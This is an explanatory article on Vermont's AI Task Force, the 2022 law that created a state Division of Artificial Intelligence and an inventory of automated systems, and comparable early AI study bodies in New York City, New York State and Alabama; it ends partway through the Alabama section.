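# The Vermont AI Task Force and its legacy among early US state AI studies

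## What the task force recommended and what Vermont enacted

The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force studied artificial intelligence (AI) for the state from September 2018 to January 2020. It described its work as the first formal investigation of AI launched by any US state. The task force advised the legislature to create a permanent, independent commission on AI and to adopt a code of ethics for people who develop or use the technology in Vermont. The law that followed in 2022, Act 132, was narrower. It created a Division of Artificial Intelligence within the Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state government's information technology, and an Advisory Council for the Division's director.

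The task force was a study commission, which a legislature creates by law to investigate a subject and recommend action, often because few legislators know the subject well. The law names the offices and associations that supply the members, and it sets a deadline for their work. The members can hold hearings, write a report and suggest legislation, but they have no power to regulate. After they disband, someone else has to introduce a bill and find the votes and money for it. In Vermont that took more than two years, and the bill changed form twice before it passed.

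### The task force and its report

The legislature created the task force through Act 137 of 2018, which began as bill H.378. According to the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, the members had to study AI and advise the state on how to grow its young technology markets responsibly, use AI in government, and regulate the field. Representative Brian Cina, a Progressive from Burlington, led the effort to create the task force. VTDigger (2019), a Vermont news site, reported that he was worried about unjust uses of AI and about public officials who do not understand how powerful it is.

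The task force had 14 seats, including one for organized labor. StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI 'code of ethics'* reported that government and academia also had representatives. Members included John Dooley, a retired justice of the Vermont Supreme Court; Donna Rizzo, a professor of civil and environmental engineering at the University of Vermont; and Mark Combs of the Agency of Digital Services. All three later testified on the bill that grew out of their report, with Combs speaking for the agency that would receive the new Division.

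The task force began meeting in September 2018 and met roughly monthly. The original law covered work in 2018 and 2019, and Act 61 of 2019 extended the task force into 2020. *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (Chelsea Canada, 2025), a presentation to Vermont legislators, names H.16 as the bill behind the extension. The extended terms allowed up to 15 meetings and required a report to one House and one Senate committee by January 15, 2020. The task force met 15 times, also held five public hearings, and delivered the report on the day it was due.

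The task force made six recommendations in its report. The two central ones were to establish a permanent commission on AI and to adopt a code of ethics. The other four were to offer incentives for AI businesses to grow in Vermont, support responsible use of AI by government, improve AI education and workforce programs, and expand efforts to teach the public about AI's capabilities and risks.

The task force advised against new AI-specific regulations for the time being, though a majority of members expected that the state would have to regulate later. StateScoop reported that members objected to regulating the technology itself because they thought doing so would have unintended consequences. Their concern is understandable, since "AI" covers many different uses. In *Legislative Report 1/22/2022*, a newsletter to constituents, House member Yantachka (2022) mentions route guidance and weather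 prediction alongside facial recognition, and a rule written for "AI" would apply to all of them.

In a different part of the report, which Yantachka quotes, the task force argued that states should eventually act because they have a role to play, especially where national and international bodies are doing nothing. It added that states compete for the economic rewards of large technological changes, and that a state that works out a good response early can shape policy around the country. These arguments were compatible with delaying rules as long as someone kept monitoring the field.

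The permanent commission was to judge when the time for regulation had come. The members wanted it to be independent, with its own staff and funding, and to examine private companies' AI as well as the government's. The report's draft code of ethics was equally broad, intended for AI development and use throughout Vermont. A study commission that disbands after delivering its report cannot judge when regulation is needed, but a permanent one with money and staff could at least have brought the question back to legislators each year.

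### H.410: from commission to Division

Cina introduced H.410 in 2021 with Representatives Kevin Christie, Laura Sibilia and Tristan Toleno. As introduced, the bill followed the task force's design fairly closely. It would have created an independent commission of 16 members and appropriated $80,000 for it.

The House Committee on Energy and Technology worked on the bill for most of a year. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use and oversight of artificial intelligence* (2022), the official record of the bill, lists the witnesses by date. Dooley and Rizzo spoke on April 1, 2021. A week later the committee heard from the Secretary of Digital Services, John Quinn, with Combs and the agency's chief data officer, and from two officials of the commerce agency. Stephanie Seguino, an economist at the University of Vermont, spoke next, followed by Robbie Adler of the company Faraday.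 Members kept working over the summer, according to Yantachka, who sat on the committee, and marked up the bill on January 12 and 13, 2022.

The resulting legislation combined two bills. Cina told the magazine *Government Technology* that one was meant to create an inventory of the AI in use within the state and the other a code of ethics and responsible use for state agencies (Maruri, 2022, *Vermont Bill Could Create a Permanent AI Commission*). The idea of an inventory went back to 2020, when police asked for an exemption from Vermont's new ban on facial recognition so that they could identify victims and offenders in child sexual abuse cases. Cina said that no list existed of where the state was using AI.

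The rewritten bill still had a commission, but a much smaller one. It had seven members, sat inside the Agency of Digital Services and covered only AI in state government, no longer the private sector. These limits were already in the bill that the House passed. In *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a statement by the Vermont consumer advocacy group VPIRG, Cina welcomed the unanimous House vote and described a commission that would study and monitor AI systems that the state government develops, employs or procures.

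There is little public explanation of why the bill was narrowed. Cina told Maruri that the House Committee on Appropriations had heard testimony and narrowed the bill's scope, and that spending money always raises concern. Cina argued that oversight would save money, since a harmful use of AI could lead to a million-dollar lawsuit. But the narrowing seems to have started earlier. Appropriations reviewed the bill on January 20, 2022. Two days later, Yantachka wrote that Energy and Technology had already voted out a version with a commission "under the auspices of the Agency of Digital Services", and that Appropriations had yet to act on it. Energy and Technology had therefore placed the commission inside the agency. Agency officials had testified to that committee in April 2021 and again on January 11, 2022, the day before the mark-up began, so they had a chance to shape the outcome, but the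 witness list doesn't show what they asked for.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations made the last large change. It took up H.410 on April 6, 2022, and heard from most of the same people, along with Mark Hughes, executive director of Justice for All. Its April 20 draft, in the records of the Vermont General Assembly, replaced the whole House text and created a Division instead of the commission. *Side-by-Side Comparison* (Wasserman, 2022), a summary by the legislature's counsel, compares the versions the House and Senate passed. The Senate created the Division and the Advisory Council as separate bodies. It kept the one staff post from the House bill but made it "exempt" (outside the ordinary civil service) and had the agency pay for it from existing resources.

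| | H.410 as introduced (2021) | H.410 as the House passed it (2022) | Act 132 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | Independent commission | Commission inside the Agency of Digital Services | Division inside the Agency of Digital Services |
| Members | 16 | 7 | 10, on an Advisory Council |
| Subject | AI throughout Vermont | AI in state government | AI in state government |
| Money | $80,000 appropriation | One post, with an appropriation | One post, from the agency's existing resources |

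Wasserman lists the changes but gives no reasons for them. Cost may have been one, since the new funding arrangement fits what Cina had said about cost, and an agency's budget can more easily pay for a post inside the agency than for a free-standing commission. But cost doesn't explain why the Senate didn't let a commission make the decisions, since it could have done so and saved the same money.

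Some of the Senate's changes strengthened the bill. Officials reporting on the inventory of automated decision systems in state government would now have to describe what was needed to fix any system they judged problematic. A report due in January 2023 had to address conflicts of interest, and another due in 2025 had to consider whether the Division should have additional duties. The two chambers agreed on the bill without a conference committee. Governor Phil Scott approved it on May 24, 2022, and the chapter creating the Division and the Council took effect on July 1.

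### What the new structure left out

The largest loss from the task force's recommendations was the independence it had wanted for the new body. Under the current text of the law, the Vermont General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence*, the Secretary of Digital Services appoints the Division's director, who reviews AI that state government develops, uses or buys. The Secretary or a designee also sits on the Advisory Council. The agency that runs the state's computer systems therefore chooses the person who reviews them. There is a practical case for this arrangement, since a reviewer inside the agency can find out what is in use more easily than an outsider could.

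Act 132 also gave the members' votes less weight. VPIRG had expected the House's commission to adopt standards for the state's use of AI and to develop the code of ethics. Under the act, the Division proposes a code, the Agency of Digital Services adopts it, and the Council gives advice. The Division must update its proposal every year and can recommend laws to the legislature, but the statute does not empower it to prohibit an agency from using a system.

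The first Advisory Council had ten seats. Six went to state officials or their designees: the Secretaries of Digital Services and of Commerce and Community Development, the Commissioners of Public Safety and of Health, the Executive Director of Racial Equity, and the Attorney General. The American Civil Liberties Union of Vermont held another. For the other three, the Chief Justice appointed an expert in constitutional and legal rights, the Governor appointed a member with experience in ethics and human rights, and the Vermont Academy of Science and Engineering appointed an academic. Labor lost its seat, and no member represented companies that make AI.

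The law also omitted the duty to report on jobs. Its closest provision requires the Division's annual report to the legislature, due each January 15, to cover the effect of the state's own AI on residents' "liberty, finances, livelihood, and privacy interests." That would include a state system that wrongly cut off someone's benefits, but not a private employer that replaced its staff with software.

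The task force's economic incentive recommendations were the subject of a separate bill, H.920. The House first read it on February 11, 2020, less than four weeks after the task force reported, and sent it to the Energy and Technology committee. Two days later, the House moved it to the Committee on Commerce and Economic Development. *VT H0920* (2020), an entry in LegiScan's database of state bills, records no further action and lists the bill as dead.

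Act 132 did not include education or retraining either. The sections listed in Wasserman's comparison cover findings, reporting and procurement rules, the inventory, the new bodies, their reports, one post and an effective date, and none sets up a course or training program. Cina tried a separate bill in 2022, H.724, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to artificial intelligence and workforce development* (2022). It was a "short-form" bill, which states a purpose and leaves the text for later. Its stated purpose was to carry out the task force's recommendations and improve education and workforce programs in AI, but it contained no programs, funding or deadlines.

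Vermont did more to enact the recommendation on public understanding. The law requires the Advisory Council to conduct public outreach and education on AI, in consultation with the Division's director.

### The 2026 amendments

Legislators added six members to the Advisory Council in 2026. At a House committee hearing that February, Miles Latham, the state's director of AI, was asked about a seat for the Vermont Psychological Association. He supported the idea and said a broader array of perspectives would improve the Council, according to an unofficial transcript by Golden Dome VT (2026). The expansion did not include a seat for the association.

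The Vermont General Assembly added four seats through Act 101, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the Governor signed on May 18. They went to one member with experience in health care, one with experience in public education, the State Treasurer, and a Governor's appointee with relevant expertise. The act also gave the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers the choice of the ethics member and replaced the Commissioner of Health with the Secretary of Human Services. A month later, the legislature added the Director of Professional Regulation and the head of the Vermont Board of Medical Practice through Act 156, *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). This brought the total to 16 seats, the same number as in Cina's original commission.

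State officials or their designees hold nine of the 16 seats, a slightly smaller share than in 2022. A union again has a role in choosing members, because the Vermont-National Education Association, the teachers' union, appoints the education member. But the law requires that member to have experience in public education, and it still provides no seat for workers in general.

Act 132 created the Division without an end date, but the section that creates the Council is set to be repealed. Act 101 also postponed that repeal from June 30, 2027, to June 30, 2030. By January 15, 2027, the Council must give the legislature any reasons it sees for delaying the repeal further or dropping it.

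The Council's work has also widened, though the statute still describes it as an adviser on AI in state government. In *Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview*, Combs, by then the Council's co-chair, and Raiche (2025) showed legislators a timeline that listed "Scope beyond State Government" under 2024. The 2026 acts wrote some of that wider work into law. Act 101 requires the Council to recommend any changes needed in the law on health insurers' use of AI to review whether care is warranted, on generative AI in regulated professions, and on protections for neural data. Act 156 bars companies from offering mental health services to the public through AI unless a mental health professional provides the services or they are part of an approved research study. It also requires the Council to report on how mental health professionals should use AI.

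These assignments revive part of the task force's idea of a standing group that studies both private and public AI and tells legislators when to act. The Council is advisory, though, and depends on the Agency of Digital Services for administrative and technical support. Responsibility for business growth has gone to an economic task force that Governor Scott created by executive order, VTDigger reported.

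## What the ethics code and the inventory show

Vermont now has both the code of ethics and the inventory of automated systems that Act 132 called for. The code derives from the draft in the task force's report but is much narrower. The inventory came from a separate bill, because the task force did not recommend one.

### From the draft code to the 2023 code

The task force took its draft code from the European Union. In April 2019 an expert group working for the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a long document that derives four principles from fundamental rights and turns them into seven requirements for people who build or use AI. The task force condensed it into a few pages. StateScoop's *Vermont releases first state level AI report* lists the five rights as human dignity, individual freedom, democracy, equality and citizens' rights such as voting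 and protest.

The four principles in the EU text are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which means people should be able to find out how a system reached its result. The seven requirements are somewhat more practical and cover human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, equal treatment, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

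The draft code was meant to guide legislators and businesses, but it had no enforcement mechanism. The task force expected the permanent commission to maintain it as a working document. After the legislature dropped the commission, nobody had the job of turning a word like "fairness" into something a software developer could check.

The 2023 code binds only the executive branch, so it does not cover the private companies the task force had in mind. But it is more specific about what officials must do. It separates direct impact systems, whose decisions directly affect Vermonters' freedoms or the services they receive, from systems with an indirect impact. It limits the decisions a system may make on its own, requires a human to be accountable for each decision, and relies on developers to certify their systems. *AI Council Update* (Davis and Raiche, 2025), a presentation by the Advisory Council's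 chair and the state's chief data and AI officer, adds that the code distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses of AI.

Requiring an accountable human is probably the most useful of these provisions. An official who has to answer for a decision can't simply blame the software, and a resident who objects has someone to complain to. Certification offers less protection because developers certify their own work.

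The Division is responsible for checking compliance, and Act 132 gives no role to an outside auditor. The Agency of Digital Services has supplemented the Division's one position with part of other employees' time, according to the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025).

The law requires an annual update of the code, but officials do not appear to have produced one. In May 2025, Combs and Raiche recommended that the state "continue refining" the code but did not mention a new version. In September, Davis and Raiche's list of the Council's completed work included the 2023 code but no later version. It also included two sets of guidelines from 2024, which apply the code to particular uses of AI. The guidelines may have seemed more urgent than a revision, but they do not fulfill the duty to update the code each year.

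### Where the inventory came from

Cina proposed an inventory in H.263, a bill with six other sponsors, which the House read for the first time on February 16, 2021. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to State development, use, and procurement of automated decision systems* (2021) shows that the bill went to the Committee on Energy and Technology that day and no further. The inventory survived as part of H.410.

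Other states were considering similar bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* describes a record number in 2021, prompted by concern about racial bias and unfair outcomes. Its example of an inventory requirement is a Vermont bill, which it lists as H.236, apparently a mistake for H.263. A New York bill would have required external audits, and one in Washington State would have prohibited some unfair systems. Vermont's approach was milder, since legislators can learn about a system from an inventory without restricting its use.

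### How the inventory works

*Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory*, in the Vermont Statutes Online, defines an automated decision system very broadly, as any algorithm that analyzes data to make or support a government decision, judgment or conclusion. The system does not have to involve machine learning, so a spreadsheet that ranks grant applications would qualify. Under the law, a system is "final" if it decides without human intervention and "support" if it informs a person who then decides.

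The Agency of Digital Services must find every such system that state government is developing, using or buying, and record seven groups of facts about each. The Division, which is part of the agency, then reviews the list, so the agency is in effect reviewing its own list. The Division must consider whether any system affects residents' constitutional or legal rights, and whether the state could incur liability. The Vermont General Assembly also requires the Division's annual report to address whether the state should use or prohibit systems that have not been tested for bias.

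Shawn Nailor, then the interim Secretary of Digital Services, sent the first inventory to legislators on December 1, 2022, in *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (Nailor, 2022). It listed 11 systems, most of which dealt with roads, maps, documents, computer security or running the state's own network. One of the simplest was a University of Vermont system that finds road signs in photographs for the state's Agency of Transportation, and its entry gives a good idea of what the law requires.

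| Facts the law requires | Entry for the road-sign system, December 2022 |
|---|---|
| Name and vendor | Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs, University of Vermont |
| Capabilities, including foreseeable ones not in use, and any independent decisions | Classifies signs and estimates their distance and direction from the camera. Could learn to find guardrails or pavement markings. Independent decisions: yes. Impact: "Direct", with the description "None" |
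| Data going in and coming out | Photographs of the road ahead, from annual surveys; locations of signs |
| Independent testing for bias | Not tested |
| Purpose, decisions and benefits | Keeps the list of signs up to date and supports decisions about replacing them |
| Storage and sharing | Secure state database; shared with the university for further development |
| Costs, savings and funding | Blank |

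Readers can learn from the entry where the photographs come from, who else gets the data, and what the state might do with the system next. But the system is listed both as making independent decisions and as supporting human ones. Nailor explained that AI generally makes some level of decision, so the answer to the question about independence would always be yes. He proposed asking whether a system can *act* on its own.

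The agency labeled the impact of four of the 11 systems "direct", but for three of them it described the impact as "None". By January 2024, only two sets of tools in a longer list had the label, according to the Vermont Technology Alliance's *What Does Vermont's Public AI Inventory Reveal?*, which summarizes a review by *Government Technology*. The road-sign system no longer had it. The 2023 code had defined direct impact in the meantime, which may explain the change.

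No independent third party had tested any of the 11 systems for bias. The agency gave dollar figures for only two: $780,000 for CrowdStrike Falcon, which detects break-ins on state computers, and $250,000 a year for Brainware, a document sorter that the agency said was not yet in use. It did not estimate savings for any system.

### The agency's case for a different inventory

Nailor asked legislators to narrow the inventory to AI systems. He argued that the existing definition covered "numerous apps, algorithms, spreadsheets, and personal productivity tools" that posed little risk. The agency had already left out spam filters, spell checkers and mobile phone assistants, although the law does not exempt them.

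There are strong practical reasons to limit what the inventory covers. Few people would read a list of every spreadsheet in state government, and compiling it would take time that the agency could spend on riskier systems. But simple software can also do serious harm. A fixed rule that wrongly flags an application as fraudulent hurts the applicant about as much as a machine learning model that makes the same mistake.

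Gen TAX, an example from Vermont, scores tax returns for fraud risk. The agency classifies it as rules-based and reports that it holds suspicious returns for later processing. A definition limited to AI could therefore exclude one of the entries that matter most to residents. Nailor proposed keeping any system that seemed to pose a risk, but officials would need to know about a system and examine it before judging its risk.

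Nailor's other main proposal was that the inventory show whether an agency was monitoring a system's results for bias, what it had found and how it had fixed any problems. He wrote, citing advice from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a system can pass a bias test and still produce biased results because of how an agency uses it. He also pointed out that bias is not always the relevant problem. For the road-sign system, it would be more useful to know how many signs it misses.

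Nailor's remedies depended on where a problem arose. If software behaved unexpectedly for families with more than four children, for example, staff could send those cases to manual review, check the software's results before using them, or give caseworkers an easy way to appeal. If those steps were not enough, the agency could retrain the system or shut it down.

Monitoring is a good idea, but it's a poor substitute for independent testing. An agency that monitors its own system has a reason to interpret the results favorably, and it learns of a problem only after the system has affected people, whereas an outside test can find some problems earlier. Nailor recommended adding monitoring to the inventory, which would have allowed for independent testing as well.

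The existing law requires the agency to record whether an independent party has tested a system, but it does not require anyone to test it, so "untested" is a permissible answer.

Legislators have not amended the inventory section since 2022, but it doesn't prevent the agency from recording more than the minimum. The agency has since added a field that separates AI from rules-based and other systems. It could add the monitoring fields, which the published entries still lack, in the same way.

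### The 2026 inventory

The latest inventory, in the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026), contains 26 systems, up from 16 in both January 2024 and January 2025. The additions include two systems that screen trucks near weigh stations, two legal research and document tools in the Attorney General's office, and software that lets ambulance crews dictate patient records.

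Concourse's *IT Status Report & Strategic Plan* (2026), a secondary profile of Vermont's government technology dated February 23, puts the state's inventory at 37 AI systems. It cites the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2025 Annual Report* (2025), but that report lists 16. The better figure to use is 26, from the agency's 2026 list, which was published a month before the Concourse profile.

According to the agency, only two entries directly affect residents. One is Okta, which decides when someone logging in must provide extra proof of identity, and the other is a group of unnamed security tools that detect and stop attacks. Both make final decisions, so the code's limits on autonomy matter most for systems like these. Letting security software act without waiting for a person makes sense because an attack can spread quickly, but neither entry names the human accountable for its decisions.

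The agency labels 21 other systems "indirect", including some that could seriously affect residents. One is Gen TAX, and it is hard to see why delaying someone's tax return is less direct than asking for a second password. Another is the ambulance software, and the agency acknowledges that unreviewed errors in it could harm patients. The remaining three entries are one system with no impact and the two truck-screening systems, for which the agency describes benefits such as safer roads but doesn't choose a label.

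The bias results are still thin:

- Fifteen systems are "Not tested", including Okta, Gen TAX and both truck-screening systems.
- Five are "Unknown", including the ambulance software. Speech recognition can work less well for some accents, so a test would be worth having there.
- The other six have a mixture of answers. The entry for the security tools reads "Various", and a contract search tool has "low risk of bias" without any mention of a test.

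Where the agency does report testing, as it does for Microsoft's Copilot and its own chatbot, it relies on tests of the commercial product or the underlying model. It does not report any test of how Vermont uses them. Nailor warned about this gap in 2022.

The cost information has become worse. None of the 26 entries includes a cost, and the agency says, as it did the year before, that it is still gathering the figures. The $250,000 previously listed for Brainware is gone, although the agency still describes the system as not yet in use.

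Nobody seems to have checked the entries closely. Several contain "nan", a placeholder that data software inserts when a value is missing. Cloudability was due to replace CloudHealth, a tool for managing computing costs, in 2022. The 2025 inventory lists Cloudability instead of CloudHealth, but the 2026 inventory lists CloudHealth again and omits Cloudability. The agency may have changed products again, or someone may have worked from an old list.

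### ChatVT

The inventory has no separate entry for ChatVT, the state's internal chatbot, though the agency may have counted it under Azure OpenAI, which had one. The agency launched ChatVT in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and reported nearly 200 active users by the end of that year. It also described the chatbot in its January 2025 report.

By December 2025, more than 700 state employees were actively using ChatVT, and 15% of the workforce had tried it. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services says the tool costs about $1 per user because the agency built it in-house. Employees can use it to search and discuss documents, and those who need more can buy commercial tools. The cost appears in the report's account of the year's work but not in the chatbot's inventory entry.

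The inventory now lists ChatVT as support for research and writing. Elsewhere in the same report, the agency credits it with resolving 15% of incidents at the state's computer help desk without human intervention. The inventory should also list this separate, more autonomous use.

The agency also reports "dozens" of AI pilots. Some may use tools already in the inventory. But the law covers systems still in development, so any separate pilot system that makes or supports government decisions belongs in the inventory too.

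### The 2024 guidelines and H.752

In 2024 the Division recommended procedures for approving AI systems, notifying people about them and handling appeals. Davis and Raiche list an impact assessment, a monitoring plan and a standard notice for systems that make decisions. They compare the notice to a nutrition label. Separate guidelines cover state employees' use of generative AI, including for translation in emergencies.

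It is unclear how closely agencies follow these procedures. In January 2025, the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence still listed a process for procurement and monitoring as a future task. That year the agency introduced a form for disclosing AI during procurement, and by September officials had trained more than 300 employees. The 2026 inventory has no place to record a completed assessment, a notice or an appeal, so it doesn't show, for example, whether the state tells taxpayers whose returns are on hold that software flagged them.

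In January 2026, Representatives Monique Priestley and Laura Sibilia introduced H.752, a bill that would have filled some of these gaps. The bill (Vermont Legislature, *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services*, 2026) would have added five items to the inventory: foreseeable misuse, risks to health or safety, cybersecurity and privacy risks, the use of sensitive data, and any procedure for notifying the people affected.

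The bill would also have required the agency to ask a government body, in writing, to stop using a system that produced biased results, posed unreasonable safety risks, was likely to be misused without proper safeguards, or protected personal data poorly. The agency would have had to report any such requests to legislators each year. It could not have ordered anyone to comply, but a government body would have found it awkward to ignore a request that legislators knew about.

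The bias provision applied only when the agency found that a system produced biased results, so it would have done nothing about the 15 untested systems. In its entry for ChatVT, the agency acknowledges that tests found bias in GPT-4 and says it relies on guidelines for employees to reduce the problem. Read literally, the bill might have required the agency to request an end to its own chatbot but take no action on Gen TAX. The rule would have made more sense with a requirement to test systems that have serious effects.

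The House referred H.752 to its Committee on Energy and Digital Infrastructure on January 22, 2026, but the Vermont Legislature lists no hearings or witnesses for it. The inventory section remained unchanged after the 2026 session.

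## How New York City, New York State and Alabama compared

New York City, New York State and Alabama also set up bodies to study AI in 2018 and 2019. New York City's task force delivered a report, though its members spent much of their time trying to find out which automated systems the city was using. Alabama's commission met, but its report is hard to find. New York State's commission may never have met.

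| Body | Created by | What it could examine | Size | Report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City task force | Local Law 49 of 2018 | City agencies' automated decision systems | 20 members | November 2019 | An algorithms officer, by executive order in 2019; a reporting law in 2022 |
| Vermont task force | Act 137 of 2018 | AI throughout Vermont | 14 seats | January 2020 | A Division and an Advisory Council, by law in 2022 |
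| New York State commission | Chapter 110 of 2019 | Eight subjects, including liability, jobs and weapons | 13 seats | Due December 1, 2020; no public record of one | A 2023 bill to create the commission again, which the governor vetoed |
| Alabama commission | Joint resolution of 2019 | AI and related technologies, mainly for economic growth | 18 seats (25 members by another count) | Due May 1, 2020; no copy readily available | A standing advisory council |

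### New York City's task force

The New York City task force grew out of a bill that James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced in August 2017. Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about decisions that city agencies made with algorithms. His bill would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used for policing, imposing penalties or targeting services, and let the public test them.

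*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes how the bill was narrowed. City officials doubted that agencies could comply and worried that publishing the code would weaken security and help people game the systems. A later draft replaced that requirement with a public list of systems and added a task force. The final version dropped the list and kept only the task force. The council passed it 47–0 in December 2017, and it became law the next month without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

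Richardson edited this account for the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder, Meredith Whittaker, sat on the task force. Critics of the task force wrote it, but the task force's own report confirms the main disagreements.

The law required the task force to recommend how the city should choose systems for scrutiny, explain automated decisions to the people affected, detect unequal effects on groups such as racial minorities or disabled people, respond to the resulting harm, and inform the public. The task force also had to consider whether the city could archive its systems and their data. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reported that the city used algorithms to help assess risks to children and classify jail inmates.

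The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) lists 20 volunteers. Eleven came from outside city government, including computer scientists, civil rights lawyers and the head of a technology industry group. The other nine were city officials, three of whom chaired the task force. Recommendations required consensus, so the outsiders' majority gave them little advantage.

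### The dispute over access

New York City's mayor appointed its task force in May 2018. Almost a year later, two of its members told the City Council that they still knew nothing about the systems they were supposed to study (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). They said the city had not identified any of these systems, despite repeated requests. The day before the hearing, the city had suggested that it might provide two examples but gave no date.

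The city cited privacy and security in refusing to give the task force information. These concerns are reasonable for some systems, such as police tools, but Stoyanovich and Barocas argued that members needed basic details about real systems to weigh them. The law gave members no right to demand information, and it expressly did not require disclosures that would break other laws, endanger the public, interfere with police work or reveal proprietary information. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to give the task force legal authority to request information if the city kept refusing.

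A second obstacle was the definition of an automated decision system. The law covered any computerized algorithm that agencies used to make or help make decisions, which could include a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Some members thought such a broad definition would make the important systems hard to find among trivial ones. Vermont's Agency of Digital Services later made the same argument about its inventory. Others, including Whittaker, wanted to keep the definition broad and judge each tool by how an agency used it. In April 2019, the chairs told the council that members had not agreed on a definition and that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems.

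Without a definition, officials could say they didn't know which systems to show, and members who saw no examples had little to test a definition against. The task force had started to develop "ADS Cards", forms on which a system's developers and operators would give specific details about it. The city had members abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons that Stoyanovich and Barocas said were unclear. The cards could have started an inventory much like the one Vermont later required by law.

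A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published its own list of known systems, compiled from news reports and public documents. The city eventually set up a legal review process and showed the task force four examples, from its transportation, police, education and fire departments. Members still could not tell from these how many systems the city had or which ones mattered most.

### What the task force recommended

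The central recommendation was a new "Organizational Structure" within city government to guide agencies' use of automated systems. It would write guidelines for prioritizing systems based on factors such as their effect on people's liberty or finances, their use of personal information and how easy they were to explain. Agencies would report on their highest-priority systems, and the city would publish the results where the law allowed. Residents would get an online portal for questions about automated decisions.

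The members also proposed a process for finding unequal effects, in which agencies would at least compare a system's outcomes and errors across the populations it could affect. This is one of the more concrete parts of the report, and it is more specific than anything Vermont's inventory requires about bias. But agencies would mostly assess their own systems, and the members let the new office decide which systems to review and when.

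Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report gives it only the functions everyone could accept. The members acknowledged that reaching consensus sometimes meant choosing a general recommendation over a more specific one. They made little progress on archiving because they couldn't agree on which parts of a system the city should keep, or for how long.

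### The critics and the city's reply

Albert Fox Cahn, one of the original members and the head of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, complained that the 36-page report had only eight pages of policy recommendations. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, quoted a member who called the report "a waste". Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) quoted Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who called the members' failure to learn what tools the city used "very problematic".

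City spokesperson Laura Feyer replied by pointing to the four systems that members had reviewed. She said the report reflected an "overwhelming consensus" on recommendations the city could act on, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*.

The critics were right about access, and four late examples don't really resolve their complaint. But secrecy explains only part of the report's vagueness. The members also disagreed about how much power the new office should have, and they might have disagreed just as much if they had seen a complete list of systems.

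On November 19, 2019, the day he released the report, de Blasio acted on its main recommendation by signing an executive order that created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. The officer would write guidelines, develop a process for agencies to report their systems, and work with one committee of agency staff and another of appointed members of the public. Stoyanovich, who had criticized the city in April, called the order "a necessary step" in a statement published in the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (2019).

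The officer would report to the director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, who had chaired the task force. Cahn's group, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, doubted that the officer would have enough power. In *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), the group noted that the city had not budgeted for the post and that nothing guaranteed the officer a full list of systems.

Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as chair of the technology committee, tried to fix the second problem. A week after the order, he introduced a bill that would make agencies report every automated decision system they used each year. The committee held a hearing in January 2020 and then deferred the bill. The city adopted annual reporting on agencies' algorithmic tools through Local Law 35 of 2022, more than four years after the council dropped a public list from Vacca's bill.

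### New York State's commission

New York State's commission had a much broader scope than the city's task force. Its members were to study existing state law, other states' policies, criminal and civil liability, jobs, confidential information, weapons, the effect of regulation on the technology industry, and AI in government. Legislators had introduced an earlier version of the bill in the 2017–2018 session. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3971B* (2019) shows that the 2019 bill first proposed 11 seats and seven subjects. Amendments added government AI and two seats, one for an appointee of each public university system.

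The New York State bill was the only one of nine before the Senate's internet and technology committee to pass both houses that year, according to the New York State Senate's *2019 internet and technology committee annual report* (2019). Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it, and his office promised meetings with businesses, nonprofits, academics and government bodies.

The state law did little to make sure that the work would start. The New York State Assembly's *An Act creating a temporary state commission* (2019) set no deadline for appointing members and provided no money beyond their expenses, while New York City's law gave the mayor 120 days to convene the task force. The state law also called for the members to elect a chair with "all members being present". Read literally, this meant that a single vacancy or absence could stop the commission from electing one.

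No list of appointees, minutes or report from the commission appears to be publicly available. The commission may have met without leaving much trace online, but there is no sign that its members delivered their report, which was due 30 days before the law expired on December 31, 2020.

In 2023 legislators passed a bill to create the commission again, with the same 13 seats and eight subjects. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6402* (2023) suggests that its sponsors considered the questions from 2019 unanswered, although AI had changed enough by then to justify a new study anyway. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill that November. New York governors tend to resist studies by bodies outside their direct control, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Kathy Hochul Vetoes Bill Forming AI Study Commission* (2023), and the governor would have chosen only five of the 13 members.

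### Alabama's commission

Alabama's commission focused more on growth than on oversight. Jabo Waggoner, a Republican state senator, proposed it with support from the head of the Birmingham Business Alliance. Appointees needed professional qualifications in AI, workforce development, technology or computer science, according to Yellowhammer News' *Waggoner helping Alabama lead on artificial intelligence growth*. Some of the civil rights advocates on New York City's task force might not have met that requirement.

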